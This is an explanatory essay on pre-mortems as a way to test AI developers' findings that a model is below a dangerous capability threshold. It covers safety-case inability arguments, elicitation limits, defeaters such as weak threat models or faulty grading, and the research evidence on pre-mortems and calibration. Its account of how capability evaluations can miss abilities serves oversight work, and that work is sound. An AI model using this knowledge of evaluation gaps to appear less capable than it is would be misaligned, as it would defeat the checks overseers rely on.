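# Pre-mortems on findings that an AI model is below a dangerous capability threshold

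## What is a pre-mortem on a below-threshold determination?

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people assume that a plan or judgment has already failed and explain why. Unlike the medical post-mortem it is named after, it takes place while there is still time to act on the explanation. Project teams hold pre-mortems on their plans, but the exercise also works on judgments. Before releasing a new model, AI developers assess whether it could help someone cause catastrophic harm, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, and they often conclude that it could not. In a pre-mortem on that conclusion, people suppose that the model did help someone cause such harm and work out what the assessors got wrong.

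A below-threshold determination is a developer's recorded judgment that a given model has not reached a given capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Most companies' safety policies outline such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of those policies.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets the rules for Google DeepMind's models, a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. If a model does reach a critical threshold, Google wants a safety case before general release, meaning a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A developer that wrongly places a model above the threshold adds safeguards it did not need, while one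 that wrongly places it below releases the dangerous capability without having to write the safety case that might have exposed the error.

### The thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, effective July 8) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The policy text calls them "non-novel" and "novel" weapons production, and their short labels are CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

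CB-2 concerns weapons that nobody has made before. A model reaches this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Under Anthropic's test, a well-resourced team with the model could carry the work from design to deployment, where it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic defines these terms in footnotes, mostly by example. The harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and the small number of specialists might be in the hundreds. "Otherwise" means with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, so a determination from April and one from June apply somewhat different criteria.

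The nearest equivalent to CB-1 in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the "High" level for biology and chemistry. A model reaches this level if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The next level, "Critical", covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework its foundation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it by August. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, keeps the High and Critical levels for biology.

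Google's version is "CBRN uplift level 1", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. It applies to a model that helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

CB-1 and its two counterparts are different thresholds. OpenAI's definition covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also includes deploying it, so in principle a model could be above the first and below the second. Google describes the attacker by resources, while the other two describe the attacker by training. The baselines differ as well, and Anthropic gives none for CB-1. All three definitions use words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe". OpenAI does put figures on severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), but none of the definitions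 includes a test score, so someone has to judge whether a model's scores meet the wording.

Sometimes a developer can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and it can report that instead of "reached" or "below". In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra, and on September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet that threshold. OpenAI had earlier applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. A below-threshold determination therefore means more than a lack of proof that the model is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded in the same notice that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder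 and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Below-threshold determinations still matter for the strongest models, even though these models have passed the lower thresholds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both GPT-6.2 models are at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry, while the smaller one, Sol, remains below High for AI self-improvement. In biology, the below-threshold determination that still applies to these models is the one about Critical.

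### From test scores to a conclusion

Developers have often left implicit the argument that leads from a model's scores to the wording of the determination. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote one out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even without safeguards. OpenAI could no longer make that argument about Astra and cyberattacks, but the same structure applies in any domain where a developer still claims inability.

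Goemans and colleagues start from the top-level claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that claim, so they split broad claims into parts and replace claims about the world with claims about something measurable.

Goemans and colleagues begin with a threat model (they call it a "risk model"), which describes who would misuse the model, for what purpose, by which steps and with what help from it. In their worked example, a "technical non-expert" wants to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. A threat model's attacker profile is the skills, resources, numbers and patience it assumes the attackers have. The claim to defend is that the model gives this person too little uplift to matter, where uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than without it. Goemans and colleagues set the limit at a whole tier of skill, so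 the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". They advise developers to test at least the easiest threat models, since a model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. That inference holds only to the extent that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for models.

Assessors cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the dangerous ones. In the example these are capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. A score on either set means little until the assessors know how well non-experts and apprentices would do with only an internet search. Experiments with people are the best way to find out, though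 volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

The determination also depends on the test conditions. The model may work alone, with hints from an evaluator, or as an assistant to a human participant. In each case the result depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Under the most demanding standard that Goemans and colleagues describe, evaluators keep improving the elicitation until the model stops failing for spurious reasons and further work brings little gain. They don't require this for every threat model, since one with an unsophisticated attacker may need only limited elicitation. This is sensible, but it means that an error in the threat model can carry over into the tests. Assessors who assumed too weak an attacker will probably also have put too little effort into elicitation.

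The scores come in only at this point. Suppose the model does worse than the apprentices on both sets of exercises. The assessors then reason back from the scores to the threshold. They infer that the model lacks the skill the exercises measure, and therefore that it cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level against real infrastructure. Once the other threat models have given the same result, they conclude that the model is below the threshold. Each of these inferences can fail. A specific doubt that, if true, breaks a step in a safety argument is called a defeater. The table gives one for each link, and all of them except the grading error come from Goemans and colleagues.

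| Link | What the assessors have to believe | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The chosen attackers, methods and targets include the easiest routes to serious harm | Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the assessors never considered them |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails the exercises could not help with the real thing | Under commercial pressure, evaluators chose tasks on which the model does badly |
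| Test conditions | The tests drew out as much ability as the attacker could | A sophisticated attacker has better training data than the evaluators had |
| Scores | The results contain no material errors | Faulty grading counted successes as failures |
| Conclusion | The tested attacks, plus monitoring for new kinds, cover the risk | A new kind of attack does its damage before anyone notices it |

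Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities to the claims and carry them through the structure. For example, if assessors are 95% sure of each of five links, and the doubts are independent, they should be about 77% sure that the whole chain holds (0.95⁵). In practice the doubts are not independent, as the tie between attacker and elicitation shows, so the true figure could well be different. The remaining 23% is the probability that at least one link fails, not the probability that the model is dangerous. A failed link removes a reason for thinking the model is below the threshold, but the model may still be below it.

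Some links in the argument have no evidence under them. At several points the argument depends on a claim of completeness, such as that the assessors have thought of every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, or of every way the tests could have failed to draw out the model's full capabilities. Goemans and colleagues leave both as assumptions, and they suggest that uncertainty about completeness may be the central difficulty for safety cases on advanced AI. Running the same tests again doesn't support such a claim, so someone has to think of what the assessors might have missed.

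### Supposing that the finding was wrong

Suppose a developer has cleared a model on the cyber claim above. To run a pre-mortem, an organizer gathers a few challengers, whose task is to find what is wrong with the determination. The organizer tells them that a year has passed and that attackers with little training have used the model to do grave damage to a public utility. The challengers must treat this stipulated harm as having occurred and explain which link in the reasoning behind the determination failed.

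Each challenger writes a failure story, a causal account of how harm followed although the developer had judged the model to be below the threshold. One writes that the evaluators gave the model a handful of attempts at each exercise, whereas the attackers let it run for weeks. Another accepts the tests but blames the attacker profile, which assumed one person working alone when there were thirty. A third thinks the assessors measured everything correctly. In that account, the model gave exactly the modest help they had found and the attackers got the rest elsewhere, so the developer had set the threshold in the wrong place. The first two stories also give the developer facts to check, namely how many attempts the evaluators allowed and how large a group the threat model assumed.

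Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for explaining a future event as if it had already happened, and they have run experiments on whether it produces more or better reasons. Assuming in a pre-mortem that harm has occurred is not evidence that it will, and a vivid story about how a link in the argument failed does not make that link any weaker.

A pre-mortem differs from red-teaming, in which testers attack the model itself. Red-teamers produce new evidence about the model, whereas challengers study the argument and produce hypotheses, and may never interact with the model. Much red-teaming also looks for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak alone doesn't weaken an inability argument, because that argument already assumes there are no safeguards. Getting the model to do something the evaluators thought it couldn't do would weaken the argument,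 and a good failure story might help red-teamers decide what to try.

A pre-mortem stipulates that harm has occurred, so the assessment team cannot answer "probably nothing." They could give that answer if a manager just asked what might go wrong, and it would be a comfortable one after months of testing. The stipulation also keeps the team focused on how the assessment went wrong. "Someone steals the model" is a fair reply to the manager's open question, but it does not explain how the assessors misjudged what the thief could do with the model.

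An investigation after a real event starts from the same question as a pre-mortem, but investigators have records of what the attackers did and can discard accounts that don't fit. Challengers in a pre-mortem have only an invented outcome and the developer's own documents, so they will often finish with several conflicting explanations, quite possibly all false. An investigation can establish that a determination was wrong, whereas a pre-mortem can at most identify which link the developer should test again while doing so can still prevent harm.

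## Does assuming that failure has happened yield more or better reasons?

The figure people most often quote in favor of pre-mortems, 30%, comes from an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, before pre-mortems became popular. They were studying the more general question of how people's explanations of an event change with the way it is presented.

Mitchell and colleagues varied an event's time (future or past) and its certainty (a settled fact or only a possibility). Past events are usually certain and future ones uncertain, but an experimenter can vary the two separately. To take an invented example, one can ask why a manager will resign next spring, treating the resignation as settled, or why a former manager might have resigned last spring, leaving open whether that happened. Prospective hindsight treats a future event as both past and certain.

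People who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur, according to *The premortem*, an online textbook chapter that reviews the evidence. The event's certainty mattered more than whether it was set in the past or the future. Participants who took an event as certain gave longer explanations that relied more on specific episodes.

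If Mitchell and colleagues' result carries over, the exercise helps mainly by treating the harm as certain, and the imaginary year in the cyber example above adds little. "Attackers will do this next year, so explain how" should then produce about as many reasons as the example's wording, while "attackers may have done this" should produce fewer. An organizer who presents the harm as only possible, to make it more believable, is probably giving up the certainty that makes the exercise useful.

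The specific episodes are easier to check than a general complaint such as "the tests were too weak", because someone can look up whether the evaluators stopped each run after an hour. But each detail a challenger adds also makes the whole story less likely to be true.

### From "more reasons" to "correct reasons"

Mitchell and colleagues counted reasons but, as *The premortem* points out, did not assess how good they were. The psychologist Gary Klein brought the method to a wide audience with a two-page magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), but it reported the result differently. Klein wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The study by Mitchell and colleagues is the only research the article cites.

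Nothing supports the word "correctly." It is also hard to see how anyone could measure correctness for an imaginary event. If a manager has not resigned, there is no true reason for the resignation to compare the answers with.

Klein's version has since spread to other fields. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for people who design machine-learning systems, repeats the 30% claim, including the word "correctly". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) has nearly the same passage without that word, and cites both Klein and the original experiment. Dropping the word doesn't fix the claim, because to "identify" the reason for an outcome already means getting it right.

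The difference affects how many real problems a group finds. Suppose a group discusses a determination without a pre-mortem and lists ten reasons why it might be wrong, four of which are real problems. With a pre-mortem, the group lists thirteen. If the three extra reasons are all false, the group has found the same four problems and has more to check. If the extra reasons are as good as the first ten on average, it has found about five problems, and Klein's sentence is true only in this case. The extra reasons could even be better than the first ten, if people begin with the obvious points and leave the awkward ones until last. The 1989 experiment is compatible with all three possibilities.

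The original result only justifies expecting a pre-mortem to produce a longer list of reasons. A developer who accepts Klein's figure as stated will expect a pre-mortem to catch nearly a third more of the actual errors in a determination, and might then be too reassured when it turns up nothing that survives checking.

A longer list is still useful, because a single new and true reason is enough to refute one of the claims of completeness on which the determination rests. Thirteen reasons are more likely than ten to include one, provided the extra three don't just restate the first ten. To find out whether they do, a study has to assess the quality of the reasons by examining their content.

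### Studies that scored the reasons

The most careful attempt to answer this question is *How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016), which randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Fifty-one people used pre-mortems and 50 used brainstorming, according to *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018), a business-school project that reviews this literature. Each team first received training in its technique.

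All the teams then got the same project, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had so far carried only a contact fuse. A contact fuse sets off the charge on impact, while a proximity fuse sets it off near the target. The teams had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes to the plan.

The scenario came from a historical case, so Gallop and colleagues knew which surprises had occurred. They called these "black swans", meaning risks that are hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. A panel of senior faculty scored what the teams wrote without knowing which technique each team had used. The panel rated every risk for creativity and plausibility, and a risk counted as a "quality risk" only if it scored above 70 on both. It rated the recommended changes for creativity and usefulness in the same way. The panel also noted which risks matched the black swans.

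The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks, proposed more effective changes to the plan, and were better at finding the surprises from the historical case.

The last of these results is the most valuable because it comes closest to what Klein claimed. A match with the historical record means that the team named something that really went wrong, whereas a plausibility score reflects only what a panel finds believable. But the result doesn't fully separate better reasons from more reasons, because if the pre-mortem teams also listed more risks overall, they had more chances to name a historical surprise.

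The main weakness is the small sample. People in a team influence each other, so the sample size is the number of teams, and 101 people in teams of four to six make between 18 and 24 teams, or about ten for each technique. All of them worked on one scenario. According to Dickinson, the participants came from government and the defense industry, and some may have known the history of the torpedo. Random assignment balances that knowledge between the techniques on average, but with about ten teams for each, a couple of engineers who knew the history could shift the result.

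The scoring rule also suits some purposes better than others, because a risk that is real but dull fails its creativity test. This makes sense if the aim is to catch what everyone else would miss. But an error in a capability determination may well be dull, such as a grading script that marked correct answers as wrong, and a pre-mortem that caught such an error would still be useful.

Auditing is more like a determination than torpedo design is. An auditor judges whether a set of accounts already contains something wrong, which someone may have hidden, and an assessor judges a fact about a model that already exists. Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), in *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions on Auditors' Generation of Material Frauds*, studied 111 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. In Dickinson's summary, those who used a pre-mortem came up with more possible frauds,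 and better ones, than those who brainstormed. That summary is a single sentence, and Dickinson was then building a toolkit around pre-mortems and so was sympathetic to the method, which limits how much confidence it supports. Still, the result is in the same direction as Gallop and colleagues' and concerns a judgment instead of a plan.

Some claims about better ideas rest on weaker evidence than this. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) described two experiments in which students evaluated a university's plan for responding to a security breach. They concluded that a small procedural difference "led to better idea generation". But the results they reported were ratings of how confident the students were in the plan and how well they understood it, and they left the reasons and solutions themselves to later studies. Like Klein's "correctly", their conclusion is about the quality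 of ideas, which these ratings don't measure. (The next section covers how pre-mortems affect confidence.) Keysor and colleagues also said that few controlled, randomized experiments on evaluating plans exist.

### Results in the field

A team could list excellent reasons and still perform no better, so a master's thesis by Peabody (2017) examined performance. Fifty-two Army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises under time pressure, using a pre-mortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises.

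*Premortem light* (2016), an earlier talk on the cadet study, reported that 48 cadets made better plans and fewer errors with the pre-mortem. The talk and the thesis describe the same work, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations. According to the talk, each team used the pre-mortem for some challenges and its usual method for others. This design is useful when there are few teams, because a strong team is strong under both methods. However, cadets who had done a pre-mortem may have kept thinking that way when they returned to their usual method, which would make the two methods look more alike than they are. The cadets also knew which method they were using and may have tried harder with the new one.

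For a capability determination, the main weakness is that the cadets found out within the hour whether their plan worked, while assessors may wait months or years to learn that a determination was wrong. If nobody misuses the model, they may never learn it.

Peabody also ran two laboratory experiments comparing the pre-mortem with asking people for a worst-case scenario. Among 72 people who evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced no statistically significant difference in the number of reasons or solutions. Among 82 people who evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The pre-mortem therefore does not reliably produce more reasons than another structured exercise. Mitchell and colleagues' 30% gain was relative to considering that an event might occur, which is easier to improve on.

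In both of these experiments, the two methods did produce different categories of reasons. They apparently reveal different kinds of problems, so a team with time for both should use both.

The largest collection of real pre-mortems comes from the Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy nuclear facility. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a review by a group of the department's contractors, covers 39 pre-mortems over almost eight years. Participants identified 1,232 risks, between 11 and 60 per pre-mortem, in sessions of about three hours. After the pre-mortem, a project team typically went through the project part by part to look for more risks, then entered those it took seriously, from either step, in a register. Of 425 risks in the registers, 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortem and the rest from the part-by-part search.

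EFCOG treats the 74% as a sign of how effective pre-mortems are. But the pre-mortem always went first, and whichever method goes first is credited with every risk that both would have found. Suppose a project has 100 risks, and each of two equally good methods would find 65% of them, independently of the other. The first method finds 65, and the second finds 65% of the remaining 35, or about 23. The first then accounts for 65 of the 88 risks found, which is 74%. So the Savannah River figure is what one would expect if pre-mortems were only as good as the part-by-part review.

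There was no control group. EFCOG states that other methods produce "a fraction" of the risks in the same time, but gives no figures for them. It also breaks down the risks from each method by seriousness, and both breakdowns are 6%, 13%, 41% and 40% across the four categories. With 313 risks in one group and 112 in the other, a copying mistake seems at least as likely as such a close coincidence. The review also doesn't compare the registers with what later went wrong, so a risk counts as a success once the team has written it down and kept it.

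The record does show that busy engineers can run a pre-mortem in half a day and identify risks they consider worth tracking. EFCOG recommends against using a pre-mortem as a project's only risk assessment. It also repeats the 30% figure, as a gain of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks, citing Klein's article.

### From projects to AI models

A below-threshold finding shares some of the features that make pre-mortems attractive for projects. A team has put months into it, a release may depend on it, and people with doubts may prefer not to voice them. But most of the differences between such findings and projects are reasons to doubt that the results of research on project pre-mortems apply here.

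Projects fail often, as Klein's article observes in its opening, so people who imagine a failed project can draw on failed projects they have known. Few assessors, if any, have watched a model they had cleared contribute to a catastrophe, so they have to invent more of the story. Gallop and colleagues' experienced program managers may therefore be a poor guide to how well assessors would do this.

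A project manager can also act on a reason without checking whether it is true. In one of Klein's examples, an executive suggested that a project had "failed" because an upcoming corporate review left too little time to prepare the business case, and the manager changed the plan. An assessor who hears that the elicitation was too weak can't change the determination until someone tests the model again, so a false reason creates more work than it would for a project manager.

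Even then, the new tests may not settle the question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on how bad things could get. If the model fails again, the challenger can reply that the elicitation is still too weak. These limits make good hypotheses about what the tests missed worth having, but they also make it likely that many will stay unresolved.

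No known experiment has tested whether pre-mortems find more, or more accurate, errors in judgments about an AI model's capabilities, but there are proposals to use them in related decisions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a pre-mortem among the exercises by which a project group shows that it understands a safety decision. The group starts from a bad outcome that the safety case covers and traces it back to the points where misjudgment was most likely. It then evaluates the result by consensus and adds any new insight to the safety case. An independent peer evaluates the group's one-paragraph defense of its decision. It would make more sense for the peer to evaluate the pre-mortem too, since a group that has misjudged something is badly placed to evaluate its own account of the misjudgment. This is also a good reason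 to use a blind panel, as Gallop and colleagues did.

Developers might also want language models to act as challengers. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested models on a related task, using prompts that included a pre-mortem. The models had to predict which factual questions a set of forecasts would disagree on, and the researchers compared these predictions with the disagreements they found by reading the finished forecasts in pairs. Across 59 basketball games and 15 questions on politics, economics and science, the predicted questions matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. For the basketball games, the models had read the same scouting reports as the forecasters, so missing information doesn't explain the failure there.

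That result pools several prompts, and it concerns what forecasts depend on, which may differ from what is true. Still, it suggests an easy addition to any pre-mortem. Several assessors could separately reach a determination from the same test results, and the organizer could then look at where their reasoning diverges instead of relying on anyone to predict the weak points.

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models a task closer to a challenger's, which was to propose hypotheses from inconclusive evidence. The 988 cases included accident investigations with the conclusions removed. Zhong and colleagues also gave the models structured methods of analysis, including the pre-mortem. The effects were mixed and depended on the model, so a developer can't assume that telling a model to do a pre-mortem will improve its hypotheses.

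A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could collect old below-threshold determinations, some that later testing overturned and some that held up, and give challengers only the documents that existed at the time. Half would perform a pre-mortem and half an ordinary critique. A panel that didn't know which method each challenger had used would then count how often each group named the actual error and how often it raised a convincing alarm about a sound determination. The project studies lack the second count, which a developer would need as much as the first when deciding which failure stories justify another round of testing.

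## Does the exercise make judgments more accurate or only less confident?

People who imagine that their determination failed and explain why will probably trust it less afterwards. That is an improvement only if they trusted it too much before. Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. In *Stay calibrated* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team sets the standard that someone who is 80% sure should be right roughly 80% of the time.

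Suppose a developer is 95% sure of each of 20 below-threshold determinations, and pre-mortems lower its confidence to 80%. If 16 of the 20 are correct, the developer was overconfident and is now well calibrated. If 19 are correct, it was well calibrated before and is now underconfident, and it may spend months retesting models that were fine. Either way, it still doesn't know which determinations are wrong. To prevent harm, it would have to identify them and then add safeguards or hold back a release. Research on pre-mortems has concentrated on confidence, which is much easier to measure than accuracy or action.

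### How far confidence falls

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, under five conditions. (Klein also popularized the method.) According to *The premortem*, students who imagined that the plan had already failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. The students who listed only cons were also looking for nothing but faults, so the extra loss apparently came from assuming that the plan had failed.

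Confidence rose again when the students went on to write solutions. It rose most among those who had done the pre-mortem, perhaps because theirs had fallen the most. For a plan, the rise may be justified, because fixing a plan's faults improves it. But a doubtful determination usually needs another test, and nobody should feel reassured until someone has run it. If an organizer waits until the end of the meeting to ask how confident people are, after they have agreed on what to retest, their confidence may already have recovered. It is safer to ask before the discussion turns to remedies, and again when the new results are in.

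Keysor and colleagues found a similar drop with the security-breach plan. Fifty-three students rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that the plan would succeed. Each then imagined that the plan had completely failed, imagined that it had completely succeeded, or did an unrelated task, before rating their confidence again. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than the others, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology (d = 0.81). Imagining success had no detectable effect compared with the unrelated task.

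In a second experiment, 43 students did the pre-mortem either alone or in a group, and the effect on confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Keysor and colleagues take this to indicate that working in a group did no harm. But with only about 21 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference about as large as the one between imagining failure and the other tasks.

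None of these experiments can show that the students became more accurate, because nobody knew whether the plans would have worked. Their confidence may also have dropped because the experimenter told them to imagine that the plan had failed completely before asking how much they believed in it, which was a fairly strong hint to give a lower rating.

### Blaming the weather

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer's *Problems with Premortems*, a conference poster, reports much larger experiments, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted results in the NBA basketball playoffs (937 people) or fantasy football (708), set a health goal (615), or solved anagrams in a small pilot (85). The researchers pre-registered the three main studies, fixing their plans in advance.

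After making a prediction or setting a goal, some people imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Others imagined that they had done well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise. Each study used three of these four conditions. Everyone could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing the prediction.

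The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. Gandhi and colleagues describe this as reducing overconfidence, but they report how well people expected to do, not how close those expectations came to the results. The pre-mortem also led people to blame their imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. It made no difference to whether they took action to improve their results. With roughly 300 people in each condition of the basketball study, a large effect on action would very likely have shown up.

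Blaming luck isn't always a mistake. A basketball prediction may fail because of an injury that nobody could have foreseen. But people who imagined success gave fewer outside causes than people who imagined failure, which suggests a bias because luck presumably helps good predictions as much as it hurts bad ones.

The results on action differ from those for Peabody's cadets, who committed fewer fouls, and Gallop and colleagues' engineers, who made better changes to their plans. This may be because the cadets and engineers worked in teams with a shared plan to revise, whereas these participants worked alone on their own predictions and goals. Another possible reason is that people who blame the weather see nothing to fix.

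The work has not had the scrutiny a full journal article would get. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) published a version in the Academy of Management's proceedings. Gandhi's CV (2025) lists a writing prize for the work but does not include it under publications or working papers.

If assessors behave like these participants, they will blame the imagined harm on brilliant attackers rather than on weaknesses in their own tests. This is an inference from studies of sports predictions and health goals, and no known study has tested it on people who assess AI models. But it is plausible, because a team that has spent months on an evaluation has more to protect than someone who has just predicted playoff results.

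An excuse that blames the outside world can still be useful if the organizer makes the challenger rewrite it as an assumption in the assessment. For example, "the attackers were unusually clever" can become "we assumed that the attackers would not be clever", which is about the attacker profile that the assessors chose and can change. Challengers who had no part in the assessment should also find it easier to blame the tests.

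### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

The drop in confidence may not reflect any insight into the plan. People judge an event to have been more likely once someone tells them it happened, a tendency known as hindsight bias.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes an experiment in which students read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while others also read a final sentence that gave one of the outcomes as what had happened. Different groups got different endings, so most of the endings were false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

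In all 24 comparisons, students thought an outcome was more likely if they had read that it happened. Their estimates were 10.8 percentage points higher on average, and the odds about doubled. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. For example, in an account of a man in therapy, students who had not read an ending gave one outcome a 6.3% chance, and students who had read that it happened gave it 12.3%.

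The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read that the British won rated this fact 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still overestimated what they would have known without it. Similarly, in a pre-mortem, an odd test result the assessors had passed over could start to look like a warning, whether or not it was one.

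Fischhoff acknowledges that learning a real outcome can justify some change of mind. Someone who knows of several similar wars and hears of another Gurkha victory has learned something about such wars. The harm stipulated in a pre-mortem gives assessors no evidence about the model, because the organizer would have stipulated it whatever the model could do. If assessors become less confident, the change should come entirely from the reasons they find.

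Unlike Fischhoff's students, who believed the endings, challengers know that theirs is invented, but that doesn't seem to protect them. Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), found that people become more confident that a possibility is true after they explain or imagine it. Koehler argues that any task that has people treat a hypothesis as true produces this effect, because they frame the problem around it, look for evidence that bears on it and neglect the alternatives. Hirt and Markman describe the same effect for hypothetical future events.

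A pre-mortem is a task of this kind. Losing confidence that a plan will succeed means thinking failure is more likely, so Veinott and colleagues may have measured the effect Koehler describes and presented it as a benefit. A challenger could write a fluent but entirely false story about a model, and everyone in the room would still leave more worried about the model.

A better story makes this worse. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), reports that hindsight bias grows as the story gets better, and that it leads people to settle on a single cause and neglect other reasonable explanations. Tešić and Hahn note that people also find simple explanations easier to believe. But Roese and Vohs found that people show less of the bias if they consider other ways the same outcome could have happened. Several rough failure stories that contradict each other are therefore safer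 than one polished story, though they would not remove the effect Koehler describes, since they all still end in harm.

### Contrary reasons and calibration

The best reply to this worry is that people usually start out too confident, so lowering their confidence tends to bring it closer to their actual accuracy. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) could test this because it used questions with known answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In earlier research of this kind, people were right about only 75% of the answers they gave a 90% chance, and wrong about 20% of those they were certain of.

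In Koriat and colleagues' main test of contrary reasons, 200 volunteers first answered a set of questions in the ordinary way. For the remaining questions, they chose an answer and wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each, before saying how likely they were to be right. Only the people who wrote a reason against their answer became significantly better calibrated. They were slightly less confident and slightly more often correct. Reasons in favor had no effect, presumably because people think of those anyway. That would also explain why imagining success did so little for Keysor and colleagues' students.

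More surprisingly, writing one supporting and one contrary reason gave no significant improvement. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the contrary reasons in this group often merely qualified the supporting ones. Having 44 more people write both reasons before choosing an answer didn't help either. A capability report that presents its evidence and then adds a paragraph of limitations is rather like these pairs of reasons. Challengers will probably do better if they don't also have to defend the determination.

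People found it hard to produce contrary reasons even when instructed to. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in the contrary-reason group because they had written only or mostly reasons in favor, though the improvement remained significant with them included. A pre-mortem makes this lapse less likely because it is difficult to explain a disaster by listing reasons it could not have happened.

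But writing a contrary reason differs from a pre-mortem, because Koriat and colleagues never told participants to assume that their answer was wrong. Their procedure is closer to Veinott and colleagues' cons-only list, which reduced confidence about half as much as the pre-mortem did. So the evidence for better calibration comes from an exercise milder than a pre-mortem. The additional loss of confidence in a pre-mortem could improve calibration further or make people underconfident. Finding out would take an experiment that compares people's confidence after a pre-mortem with whether their judgments were correct.

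An earlier experiment by Koriat and colleagues suggests that the result may not transfer well to AI assessments. In it, 68 people listed every reason they could think of for and against both answers. Their calibration improved markedly, but they were still overconfident about answers they thought at least 90% likely to be correct. A developer that declares a model below a threshold for mass-casualty weapons ought to be at least that sure, so its judgment falls in the range where listing reasons helped least.

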